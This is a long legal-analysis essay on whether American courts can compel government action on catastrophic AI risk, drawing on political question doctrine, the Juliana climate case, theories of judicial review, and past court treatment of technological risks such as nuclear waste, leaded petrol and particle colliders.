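The modern test for whether a dispute is a political question comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case about legislative inaction. Tennessee's constitution required legislators to redraw their districts every ten years, but they had not done so since 1901, and by 1960 a rural vote could count for many times as much as a city vote. The Supreme Court let city voters sue and listed six signs that a dispute is a political question. One of them can be enough to end a case, and courts usually give most weight to the first two.

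The table applies the six signs to two claims. In the first, a plaintiff argues that the Constitution requires the federal government to limit frontier AI. In the second, a group complains that an agency never answered its petition for such limits.

| Sign of a political question | The Constitution requires limits on AI | An agency ignored a petition |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution assigns the issue to Congress or the President | Partly: it does not mention technology, but it gives Congress control of spending and the President a leading role in diplomacy | No |
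| Judges have no workable standard | Yes: no law defines an acceptable level of AI risk | No: the agency must answer within a reasonable time |
| Somebody must first make a policy choice | Yes: how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits | No: Congress has already chosen to require an answer |
| A ruling would show disrespect for another branch | Yes for an order to Congress, less clearly for an order to an agency | No |
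| The country has an unusual need to stand by a decision already made | Weakly: the President can revoke his June 2026 order at any time | No |
| Conflicting official positions could embarrass the country | Possibly, if the government is negotiating limits with China | Very unlikely |

A case can touch on foreign policy without becoming a political question. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups sued to make the Secretary of Commerce certify that Japan was undermining international whaling limits, which would have triggered sanctions. The Supreme Court held that judges could interpret the statute despite the diplomatic consequences, but ruled five to four that the statute left the decision to the Secretary. A court could well treat a suit against the Commerce Department over AI the same way, agreeing to hear it but ruling that the department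 has discretion not to act.

Courts would very probably dismiss a suit to make the President negotiate an AI treaty. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued the US government for failing to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of that case in 2017, partly because it raised a political question.

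The biggest problem for the constitutional claim is the lack of a workable standard. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot decide when politicians have gone too far in drawing districts to favour their own party. The Court contrasted this with the requirement that districts have equal populations, which judges can check with arithmetic. An AI plaintiff might propose a developer's own threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. But that threshold shows what one company considers dangerous, not how much danger the Constitution allows, and the company can rewrite it. OpenAI has itself invoked the political question doctrine as a defence in *Hunt*.

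### Juliana v. United States

The closest American precedent for a constitutional claim about AI risk is a climate case. In September 2015, 21 people aged 19 or younger, an environmental group, and the climate scientist James Hansen, who represented future generations, sued the federal government in Oregon. According to University College Cork's *Juliana v. US*, they wanted the government to cut emissions enough to bring atmospheric carbon dioxide down to 350 parts per million by 2100. They claimed a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life", based mainly on the Due Process Clause.

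The plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* had very good evidence of what officials knew. The court's opinion (Hurwitz, 2020) traced federal warnings about fossil fuels back to 1965 and cited a 1983 EPA report that called a "wait and see" policy extremely risky. The government had also encouraged fossil fuel use through tax breaks, subsidies and leases, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters.

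The government appealed *Juliana v. United States* before trial, and in 2020 a Ninth Circuit panel ordered the case dismissed by two votes to one. All three judges agreed that some plaintiffs had shown real injuries. One had repeatedly had to leave his coastal home because of floods. They also agreed that there was enough evidence of causation for a trial, but they disagreed about whether a court could do anything to help.

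Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, considered three possible orders. A declaration that the government was violating the Constitution would not reduce anyone's injuries. An order to stop leasing land and subsidizing fuel would not be enough, because the plaintiffs' own experts called for transforming the whole energy system. The third was an order to prepare a national plan, which Hurwitz "reluctantly" held to be beyond a court's power. Any effective plan would involve choices such as how much to spend on public transport. The plaintiffs offered to let officials make those choices, but judges would then have had to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for many decades.

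In a footnote, the majority denied that it was treating climate change as a political question. But it relied heavily on *Rucho* and on the lack of a standard, and the dissenting judge complained that this blurred the two doctrines. The plaintiffs had offered a numerical target, 350 parts per million, which plaintiffs in an AI case would lack. Even so, the majority answered that the number did not show what a court could order to reach it.

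Judge Josephine Staton compared the government to one that sees an asteroid "barreling toward Earth" and shuts down the country's only defences. She added in a footnote that the comparison was too kind, since this government had also sped up the asteroid. In her view, the Constitution does not let the government wilfully destroy the nation that it exists to preserve. She based this "perpetuity principle" on the Constitution's structure, the President's oath and Abraham Lincoln's argument against secession.

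Staton argued that courts could use as a standard the level of emissions at which the damage would become irreversible, which scientists could establish at trial. She thought that even delaying irreversible damage would be a real remedy. To show that courts could supervise such a remedy, she pointed out that federal courts had spent decades desegregating schools and had ordered an overhaul of California's prisons. The majority replied that the end of the Republic would harm all citizens equally, so no individual would have standing to sue over it. The same reasoning would count against a plaintiff who fears extinction from AI.

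AI plaintiffs will want to quote Staton, but her principle would exclude many of them because it applies only to a threat that is partly "of the government's own making" and has a point of no return. The federal government has attacked state AI laws, but it has done less to create the danger of frontier AI than it did to promote fossil fuels. Nobody has identified a point of no return for AI comparable to the one climate scientists described.

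The case lasted another five years. On 10 February 2021, in *Juliana v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit declined to have a larger panel rehear it. In June 2023 the trial judge, Ann Aiken, let the plaintiffs drop their request for the plan and ask mainly for a declaration. The Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case in May 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear it on 24 March 2025. The ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends* reflects its influence, but the case never went to trial.

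Lawyers disagree about whether the judges had a choice. Legal Planet's *Deciding a Climate Case in the Shadow of the Supreme Court* (2020) found it ironic that judges who recognized an existential threat refused to act. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that precedent required the result and that the Supreme Court had already made its doubts clear.

Some of the same lawyers' arguments returned in a narrower case, the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). Twenty-two young people challenged three of President Trump's executive orders promoting energy production, mostly from fossil fuels. They asked the court to block the orders, not to require a plan. On 2 June a panel with one appointee each of Obama, Biden and Trump upheld the dismissal. The judges reasoned that agencies could take the same steps under other laws, and that the trial court would have to examine every energy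 decision to see whether it carried out the orders. Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, objected that the young people would now have to challenge each agency action separately while the harm kept growing.

*Lighthiser* is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, but it suggests that suing over the administration's whole campaign against state AI laws would be riskier than challenging a single agency decision.

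### The case against intervention

Opponents of court intervention argue that declining to regulate is itself a policy. President Trump, for example, cancelled a signing in May 2026 and explained why, so a judge who treated the cancellation as a failure to act would be overruling his decision.

The argument is less convincing for Congress, which has never voted on binding limits for frontier models. A bill may die because most members oppose it or because their leaders spent the time on something else, and the result doesn't show which. Officials also have no right to choose silence if a statute requires them to decide. But if no statute does, a judge has no law to apply, whatever the reason for Congress's silence.

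A second argument against intervention is that AI policy also affects federal spending, the military and competition with China. Inspecting frontier developers would cost money, which only Congress can provide. The armed forces use AI, and a limit that bound only American companies might help their Chinese competitors. Hurwitz quoted an old Supreme Court description of such judgements as "delicate, complex", and involving "large elements of prophecy". The President can offer China a limit in exchange for one of its own, but a court can only restrain the American side. This is probably the best reason for a judge to refuse to order a halt to development.

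Courts have nonetheless ruled against presidents on matters of defence. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike, although his government said the troops needed the steel. But the Court only blocked an action Truman had taken without authority from Congress, and did not order him to adopt a policy. A plaintiff would do better to answer that many possible AI rules hardly affect defence. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would not slow American developers much.

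The philosopher Jeremy Waldron is a well-known defender of the objection that nobody elected the judges. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that judges should not be able to strike down legislation they believe violates individual rights if their society meets four conditions. Its elected institutions must work reasonably well, its courts must do so too, most of its people must take rights seriously, and they must disagree sincerely about what those rights require.

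Waldron finds that neither courts nor legislatures clearly produce better results. Judges give reasons for their decisions, but they often spend more time on precedents and constitutional wording than on the moral problem itself. He thinks legislatures clearly have the better process, because citizens who disagree about rights have an equal say when they elect representatives, while judges settle the same disagreement by a majority vote among themselves. Hutchinson (2008) summarizes the argument in much the same way in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*.

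Disagreement about AI fits this description well. Some people would accept a small chance of catastrophe for faster medical progress, and others would not. Legal training does not qualify judges to choose between these views. If Waldron is right, a judge who ordered limits on frontier models under a vague constitutional clause would be giving their own view of acceptable risk more weight than everyone else's.

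Waldron, however, objects to courts striking down statutes. His argument has much less force against a judge who makes an agency obey a statute, since elected representatives wrote it. The argument also assumes that democratic institutions are working, which many advocates of AI regulation deny.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies to Waldron that courts need not be better than legislatures at defining rights. He argues that both should be able to veto legislation that might violate fundamental rights, because two safeguards protect those rights better than one. This is a good defence of judicial review in general, but it offers little help to someone suing over government inaction on AI risks, because a veto can only block a law, not create a missing safety rule. It might help someone challenging a federal statute that overrode state safety rules,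 provided the statute violated a right.

Finally, a victory in court might reduce the pressure on politicians to act. James Bradley Thayer, an American legal scholar, warned in 1901 that people who routinely rely on judges to correct legislators would lose their sense of political responsibility. If a court ordered a modest reporting rule for AI developers, members of Congress could tell voters that somebody was dealing with the problem. There is little evidence that this happened with climate change. Two years after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, though it failed in the Senate.

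### The case for intervention

The simplest argument for court intervention is that courts enforce limits already in the law. Since *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), American judges have considered it their job to say what the law is. A judge who makes an agency meet a deadline that Congress set is carrying out a democratic decision.

Critics can accept this and still object to most legal claims about AI, because the argument's strength depends on the law that the plaintiff relies on. A judge has little to decide when the government has missed a deadline. But the *Juliana* plaintiffs relied on the word "liberty", and Staton relied on the structure of the Constitution. When the sources are that vague, judges have to make most of the policy themselves.

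Supporters of intervention also point out that many of the people at risk have no vote. This argument usually starts from *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), in which the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should leave most policy to elected officials but step in when the political process breaks down. It breaks down when people in power block the ways voters could replace them, as Tennessee's legislators did before *Baker v. Carr*, or when the majority's representatives systematically ignore a minority's interests.

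One argument for court intervention is that future generations cannot vote, protest or donate to campaigns, and the Constitution's preamble lists securing the blessings of liberty to "our Posterity" among its aims. But future generations also have no vote on public debt or nuclear weapons, and a judge cannot ask them what they want. The argument is also stronger for climate change than for AI. Today's voters may neglect climate damage that will mostly occur after they die, but an AI catastrophe in the next few years would kill them. They therefore have strong reason to want protection from it, even if they give too little weight to the people who would then never be born.

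American developers could also harm billions of people abroad, who have no say in American elections. Ely worried about foreigners living in the United States, whom politicians can easily ignore, but federal courts are much less likely to protect people in other countries. Those people at least have governments of their own. The European Union, for example, regulates American developers that sell there.

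Another version of the argument is that lobbying causes the inaction. A safety rule would cost a few companies a great deal, so they have reason to fight it, while each member of the public would gain too little to organize. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. That August, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million.

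The evidence that lobbyists have defeated the majority is mixed. People who support safety rules in a survey may care more about prices or health care when they vote. The Senate almost unanimously rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry favoured, and voters have just elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to Congress. Ely also did not treat every victory by a wealthy interest as a breakdown of democracy. Judges who did could overturn nearly any tax law.

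In *The Core Case for Weak-Form Judicial Review* (2017), the Australian constitutional scholar Rosalind Dixon argues that even without lobbying, a legislature may fail to protect a right that few members oppose. Other business may take priority, or party leaders may avoid a subject that divides their supporters. A court can overcome this inertia by making legislators deal with the subject, as long as they keep the last word. This describes Congress's record on AI rather well, since members of both parties want some federal law but cannot agree on whether it should override state laws.

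Courts would find it difficult to tell legislative inertia from quiet opposition. The American system also deliberately makes laws hard to pass by requiring the agreement of two chambers and normally the President. A judge who treated every stalled bill as a failure of the system would weaken this protection against new laws for people who benefit from it on other subjects.

The argument for court intervention that best fits catastrophic AI risk is that the harm could be irreversible. When a legislature makes an ordinary mistake, voters can elect new members to fix it. Staton observed that even the denial of civil rights could be corrected later, although 91 years passed between the Emancipation Proclamation and the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no later election in which to correct anything,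 so waiting for the political process makes little sense.

The majority in *Juliana* answered that some questions, "even those existential in nature", belong to the elected branches. That restates the rule without explaining why it should apply here. A better reply is that acting may be irreversible too. Officials who fear China's progress could say that a lost lead in AI might be impossible to regain. The argument for intervention also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which experts disagree about.

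If a court misreads a statute and makes an agency regulate AI too strictly, Congress can amend the statute within months, whereas an extinction that followed from a court's failure to intervene would be irreversible. This difference is a good reason for judges to hear such cases quickly and interpret agencies' existing duties broadly, but it does not let them enforce a duty that no law contains.

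### Whether developers' warnings change the argument

The *Juliana* plaintiffs could show that the government itself had understood the danger of climate change for half a century, which is better evidence than a company's warnings. The majority accepted that evidence and agreed that politicians would find it increasingly hard to deny their moral responsibility, but it told the plaintiffs to take their case to the voters. On that reasoning, Dario Amodei's estimates and Anthropic's prospectus are useful in an election campaign but do not give a court any more power.

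Developers' public warnings may weaken the claim that democracy has failed. If voters can read that developers consider their products potentially catastrophic and still elect politicians who oppose limits, it is hard to argue that voters were denied a choice. Amodei has argued that the industry must slow down, so not all developers oppose limits.

Courts have a better reason to intervene when the government keeps information secret. A judge who ordered the government to release its testing framework, which Protect Democracy has requested, would be helping voters make the decision themselves. Even Waldron's argument is no reason to object, since Congress passed the public records law.

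When a law requires officials to consider a danger, a judge can ask how they took developers' warnings about it into account. Such a warning is a good reason for demanding an explanation from officials, but not for dictating their decision, because describing a risk does not show how much of it the public should accept.

### Prods and pleas

A court that neither orders a policy nor dismisses the case can still make officials decide and give their reasons. Benjamin Ewing and Douglas Kysar developed a theory of this kind in *Prods and Pleas* (2011), an article about climate lawsuits. They argued that each branch of government should consider how its decisions could push the others to deal with a neglected problem. A branch prods another by making further avoidance "unpleasant or infeasible", and pleads with it by drawing attention to a problem and asking for a solution (definitions quoted in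 Epstein, *Beware of Prods and Pleas*, 2011).

*Massachusetts v. EPA* prodded the EPA to act, because the agency could no longer refuse to regulate greenhouse gases without a reason that the statute allowed. In *Juliana*, Hurwitz seemed only to plead with politicians, since he wrote that the case for action was compelling but ordered nothing. Congress funded a great deal of clean energy in 2022, though there is no sign that his opinion persuaded it to. In 2025 President Trump signed the executive orders that the *Lighthiser* plaintiffs challenged.

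A judge could order the Commerce Department to answer a petition for AI reporting rules by a set date and to explain how it assessed the Astra finding and the attack on Hugging Face. The department could still refuse because of competition with China. Its refusal would be a public document signed by an official, which Congress could overrule and voters could hold against the President. The elected branches would keep control of defence and spending, and legislators would find it hard to claim that the court had solved the problem.

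Richard Epstein, the law professor who wrote the reply, objects that judges should not try to send signals to politicians. He prefers clearly separate roles, in which legislators make general rules, the executive enforces them and courts hear individuals' complaints. He also thinks that private lawsuits cannot deal with a harm spread over everyone. But he mainly criticizes damage and nuisance claims against companies, and he concludes that only a federal agency could deal with global warming. A court order telling an agency to reach a decision should therefore trouble him less.

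Daniel Farber, another law professor, likes much of the theory but thinks Ewing and Kysar chose the wrong lawsuits. In Legal Planet's *Prods and Pleas/Stopgaps and Failsafes*, he argues that courts can prod other branches more effectively through administrative and constitutional law than through claims for damages. For AI, administrative law looks more promising than constitutional law, given that the constitutional claim in *Juliana* failed.

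In *Courts in the Age of Dysfunction*, Zasloff (2011) does not expect judicial pleas to work. After *Massachusetts v. EPA*, EPA officials concluded that greenhouse gases endangered the public and e-mailed their findings to the White House. The White House avoided having to respond by not opening the e-mail. Zasloff thinks judicial prods can work because they make inaction politically damaging. He would limit them to interpreting statutes and developing judge-made law, so that Congress can always reverse them, and he suggests that courts use them more readily in three situations.

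Zasloff would let courts intervene in three situations. In the first, a minority of senators has used the filibuster to block a bill that the House, most senators and the President support. AI regulation does not qualify, because President Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills. In the second, politicians have rejected settled science. Zasloff says that courts should stay out if reasonable people could disagree about the science, which rules out most claims about extinction but perhaps not claims about AI agents that break into computer systems. The third involves groups that ordinary politics tends to overlook, including those whose members are too scattered to organize. Everyone threatened by an AI catastrophe could claim to belong to such a group, so this test is too easy to meet to be very useful.

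Pressure from a court also works only if the agency has something to lose. In *Core*, the FCC stood to lose its rule if it stayed silent. Frontier AI has no binding federal safety rule that a judge could threaten to vacate, so an agency that prefers to do nothing could write a careful refusal.

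## Whether judges can assess technological risk

When an agency refuses to regulate frontier AI and explains why, a judge must decide whether the explanation is good enough. That may mean reading test results that specialists dispute, and few judges have any scientific training. Courts have faced the same difficulty with nuclear waste, leaded petrol, genetically modified crops and particle colliders. They have seldom ruled on the science itself, but they have not always deferred to agencies.

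### Problems with many connected parts

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote the best-known account of what courts do badly. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) defined a court case by how the people affected take part in it, which is by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments to a judge who owes them a reasoned decision. He had circulated the essay widely without officially publishing it, according to *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), and it has influenced lawyers in England and North America.

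Fuller thought this method fails when a problem is "polycentric", meaning that each part of the answer changes the others. He gave the example of a wealthy New Yorker who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so the lawyers have no single issue to argue about. Courts would do even worse at setting prices. A rise in the price of aluminium affects demand for steel, plastics and wood, and a rise of four cents may affect different people from a rise of three. Fuller compared such problems to a spider web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in the rest. He added that courts work too slowly for a fast-changing economy.

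A general limit on frontier models is polycentric in this sense. Suppose a judge banned the release of models above a certain level of cyber capability. Developers might keep stronger models for their own use, customers might switch to foreign ones, and companies that use AI to find security flaws would lose a tool. A slightly different limit would affect different people, most of whom would not be in court.

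But Fuller saw this as a matter of degree, and found some of it in almost every lawsuit. In one of his examples, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings on the line are no different, the railway may have to build underpasses at all of them, and construction accidents could kill more people than would die if it kept its warning signs. A judge ruling on one break-in by AI agents could likewise set a safety standard for the whole industry without hearing about the standard's side effects.

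Judges can make a polycentric problem more manageable by deciding only part of it. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch courts decided how much the government had to cut emissions and let it choose how. Setting a deadline for an agency to answer a petition has even fewer side effects. Fuller thought that only managers, or people negotiating contracts, could solve very polycentric problems. That is a good reason to have a regulator write the rules for AI, but it does not justify the regulator's failure to start writing them.

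### Genetic engineering and nuclear waste in the Supreme Court

In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a microbiologist could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. The patent office had refused because the bacterium was alive. The Peoples Business Commission, a campaign group run by activist Jeremy Rifkin, supported the refusal. The justices read warnings from scientists, including Nobel laureates, that genetic research might seriously threaten the human race.

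The Court ruled for the inventor by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the justices were "without competence to entertain these arguments", either to dismiss them as fantasies or to act on them. He called the choice a matter of "high policy" for legislators, who can investigate in ways that courts cannot.

A government lawyer defending inaction on AI would quote that passage, but the justices were interpreting a patent law that did not require anyone to consider whether an invention was dangerous. Burger also doubted that refusing the patent would stop the research. In a footnote he denied that politicians had been slow to respond, pointing out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued safety guidelines in 1976 and congressional committees had held extensive hearings. The four dissenters read the patent laws differently but did not weigh the dangers either.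 A judge applying a statute that requires officials to consider a danger would find it harder to avoid the subject.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983) is a greater obstacle, because the statute in that case did require officials to consider the danger. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, though it admitted this was uncertain. An appeals court found the assumption arbitrary because it kept the uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision.

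All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential". She also upheld the assumption because the Commission had made it only for individual licensing decisions, while separate programmes dealt with how and where to store the waste. Another reason was that the assumption was a single figure in a table that exaggerated other releases of radioactive material.

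The Commission earned this deference with a record that included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony, 1,200 pages of hearings and three staff studies. The staff even estimated that a meteor large enough to damage a storage site would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. An agency that has never studied frontier AI cannot claim to have made a scientific prediction about it, so courts applying *Baltimore Gas* would defer much more to a well-researched refusal to regulate than to a two-page one.

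*Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean, but courts still have other reasons to defer. One is the idea that agencies understand scientific and technical matters better than judges do. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024) connects this idea with *Baltimore Gas*. Justice John Paul Stevens put it more bluntly while the Court was deliberating over *Chevron*, saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

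The quotation comes from *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026), which also describes a change that could weaken the case for deference. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. The government has also been cutting its expert staff. A plaintiff could argue that judges should defer less to an agency whose specialists have left and whose leaders can lose their jobs for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. The argument is new, and it would be weaker against the Commerce Department, whose secretary the President could always dismiss.

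### Bazelon and Leventhal on leaded petrol

Judges on the D.C. Circuit had already disagreed about how closely to examine an agency's science. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a rule that reduced the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control an additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. No study proved that lead from car exhaust had harmed people by itself, though several suggested that it added to the lead in their blood. In one experiment, the blood lead of prisoners who volunteered to breathe heavily leaded air almost doubled in 18 weeks. The companies objected that even these men had not reached the level doctors treated as a warning.

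A three-judge panel struck down the rule. The full court restored it by five votes to four, holding that the EPA could act on a serious risk before anyone had proved harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reviewed the evidence study by study, including the companies' objections to each one.

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with Wright but thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate" judges was dangerous and unreliable. He wanted judges to focus on procedure, making sure that the agency disclosed its evidence, let critics respond and gave reasons that other scientists could examine. He would still have let a court reject an irrational decision, but only rarely in highly technical areas.

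Judge Harold Leventhal agreed with the result but rejected Bazelon's approach. He argued that Congress had given agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, so judges had to learn enough science to tell whether a decision was rational. They did not have to become experts or decide who was right. He summarized this position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." Leventhal thought the first panel had gone wrong because it misunderstood its role, not because it lacked technical ability.

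The D.C. Bar calls this "the debate of the decade". The Supreme Court settled part of it in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), when it ruled that courts can enforce the procedures a statute requires but cannot impose extra ones, such as cross-examination. Five years later, in *Baltimore Gas*, the Court also reversed an opinion by Judge Bazelon, this time on the substance of the agency's decision.

Bazelon and Leventhal would probably review a refusal to regulate AI differently. Suppose the Commerce Department denies a petition for mandatory testing because developers' own tests show that their models are safe. Bazelon would ask whether the department had published those tests and answered its critics. Leventhal would also ask whether the tests supported the conclusion. They wouldn't if, for example, they covered only hacking and the petition was about biological weapons. A judge needs very little computer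 science to notice that mismatch. Current law allows judges to ask Leventhal's question, although *Baltimore Gas* makes them cautious about it.

Closer judicial examination of the evidence may not always help people who want strict rules for AI. The first panel in *Ethyl* examined the evidence closely and nearly stopped a rule on lead in petrol that turned out to be right. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Developers would examine the evidence behind an AI safety rule just as closely, and that evidence is weaker than the evidence on lead.

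### Genetically engineered bacteria and eggplants

Rifkin returned to court with a new organization, the Foundation on Economic Trends, and this time he could rely on a statute that dealt with environmental danger. In June 1983 the NIH approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans to protect them from frost. The spraying would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms. The NIH's 1976 guidelines had banned such releases, but a 1978 revision let its director make exceptions. The director had suggested that clearer standards for exceptions might follow, but they never did.

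In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the experiment until the NIH had properly assessed its environmental effects. The agency had paid very little attention to whether the bacteria would spread, though its own 1976 study had identified that as a hazard. Wright, who wrote this opinion too, did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. A House subcommittee had described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", and that was enough to require a serious assessment. The court also lifted a ban on all such experiments because it was too broad.

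The Foundation won little else. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld a permit that the EPA had granted a company for a similar test after a fuller review. *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, held that the NIH did not have to update its environmental study, because newer kinds of experiment had not increased the risks. Scientists sprayed the bacteria in California in 1987. The litigation had delayed them by about three years and produced a better assessment, and the spraying did no known harm.

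This is an attractive model for AI because a judge can see that officials have ignored a danger without having to know how large the danger is. But it works only if a federal agency acts, and no agency has to approve a frontier model before release. If Congress created a licensing system, the first licence could face a challenge like the one in *Heckler*. Even then, the plaintiff would have to contend with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told courts to defer substantially to agencies' environmental studies. Caputo counts it among the cases in which the current Court still defers to agencies.

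Courts in the Philippines have gone further. In 2012 Greenpeace and others tried to stop field trials of an eggplant with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. They petitioned for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy for environmental damage that affects several cities or provinces. The Court of Appeals heard the two sides' experts together, so that they could question each other, and halted the trials in 2013.

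The Philippine Supreme Court upheld that order in December 2015. It found that scientists disagreed about the crop's safety, applied the precautionary principle, and struck down the regulation under which officials approved modified crops. In July 2016 it withdrew the whole decision because the trials had ended and the permits had expired, which left no live dispute. It never settled whether the eggplant was safe. The government approved commercial planting in 2022. In a later case, in April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for the eggplant and for golden rice, a crop designed to reduce vitamin A deficiency, until officials could show that both were safe.

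The Philippine judges engaged with the evidence, but they largely treated disagreement among experts as a reason to stop the genetically modified crops. If courts treated AI the same way, almost any plaintiff could halt a frontier model, since experts will disagree about AI for years. This approach also leaves out the harm that stopping a technology can cause. Farmers without the modified eggplant spray their crops heavily with insecticide, and children without golden rice may lack vitamin A.

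### The collider suits

Lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a 17-mile ring under the Swiss-French border, involved the most extreme risk ever brought to court. Critics feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet instead of evaporating as expected. CERN, the intergovernmental organization that runs the collider, has legal immunity in both host countries, so opponents looked for other defendants.

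Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the U.S. Department of Energy in Hawaii in March 2008, arguing that American support for the Large Hadron Collider required an environmental study. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had contributed more than $500 million, but that was under a tenth of the cost and gave it no control, so the project was not a major federal action requiring such a study. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and observed that the lack of an American study could not cause the destruction of the Earth. Neither court considered whether the collider was safe.

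A German citizen living in Zurich complained that her government had failed in its duty to protect life by not using its position in CERN to stop the experiments there. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court, which had tolerated only a residual risk from nuclear power in *Kalkar*, refused to hear her complaint. The court said she needed to give a coherent account of how the experiments could destroy the Earth and to engage with the opposing arguments at an adequate scientific level. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and the size of the feared damage did not excuse her from showing at least a conceivable connection between it and the experiments.

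The German court avoided judging the physics but still set a standard that a judge can apply to any disaster claim, though meeting it would only get plaintiffs a hearing. Plaintiffs worried about AI would meet it more easily than the plaintiff in that case. Their account of how an AI-assisted cyberattack could happen does not contradict accepted science, and OpenAI has designated one of its models as Critical for cyber capability. A claim about human extinction would be harder to explain in enough detail, but leading researchers have at least published arguments for it.

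### Johnson's case for generalist judges

The American law professor Eric Johnson thinks courts should hear more of these cases. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) focuses on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which a government laboratory on Long Island started up in 2000. Some physicists had wondered if it could produce a particle of "strange matter" that would slowly turn the whole Earth into the same material. Using one risk model, the laboratory's reviewers put the chance at no more than one in 10,000, and they wrote in their report that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

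Johnson multiplied that chance by the world's population and got more than 700,000 expected deaths. A second version of the report lowered the limit to one in 100,000, or about 70,000 expected deaths. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, which is one-hundredth of the risk to each person that the report's first limit allowed.

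Johnson's comparison is striking but somewhat unfair. One in 10,000 was an upper limit from one line of reasoning, and the true risk may have been zero. Still, the people who judged this limit comfortable worked in the same field as those who wanted the experiment. Johnson found that the laboratory later upgraded the machine and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

Johnson gives several reasons why an agency judges its own experiments badly. The agency gets the credit for a discovery but shares the risk of a disaster with everyone else. Its scientists' careers depend on the work, and psychologists have found that people misjudge rare and unfamiliar dangers. Politicians seldom correct these mistakes, partly because the danger sounds like science fiction. The law does not help much either. The statute that allows damages claims against the federal government excludes discretionary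 decisions and does not provide for injunctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act barely covers an agency's own research.

Johnson would let courts review these experiments without deferring to the agency, because judges have no careers in physics and must listen to both sides. But judges can misjudge small probabilities too, and they depend on experts. In his earlier article on the Large Hadron Collider, Johnson admitted that every possible expert had something at stake, either a career in physics or a fear of being swallowed by a black hole.

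That 2009 article offers judges a way around the physics. They would examine how the safety assessment was made, along four lines of inquiry:

- Theory: could the scientific theory behind the assessment be wrong?
- Work: could the scientists have made a mistake in applying it?
- Credulity and neglect: did they accept reassuring answers too easily, or fail to look for problems?
- Bias: did their jobs, funding or colleagues influence them?

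*Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) shows why these questions matter so much for small risks. The total risk equals the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, or 100 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, which is what Johnson wants the judge to examine.

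In 2014, for example, a drum of nuclear waste burst in a salt repository in New Mexico and released radioactive material because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The accident does not prove the Commission wrong, because the assumption in *Baltimore Gas* covered only sealed repositories and this was an open one for military waste. But experts who had calculated the frequency of meteor strikes would probably not have foreseen that the wrong packing material could cause a release.

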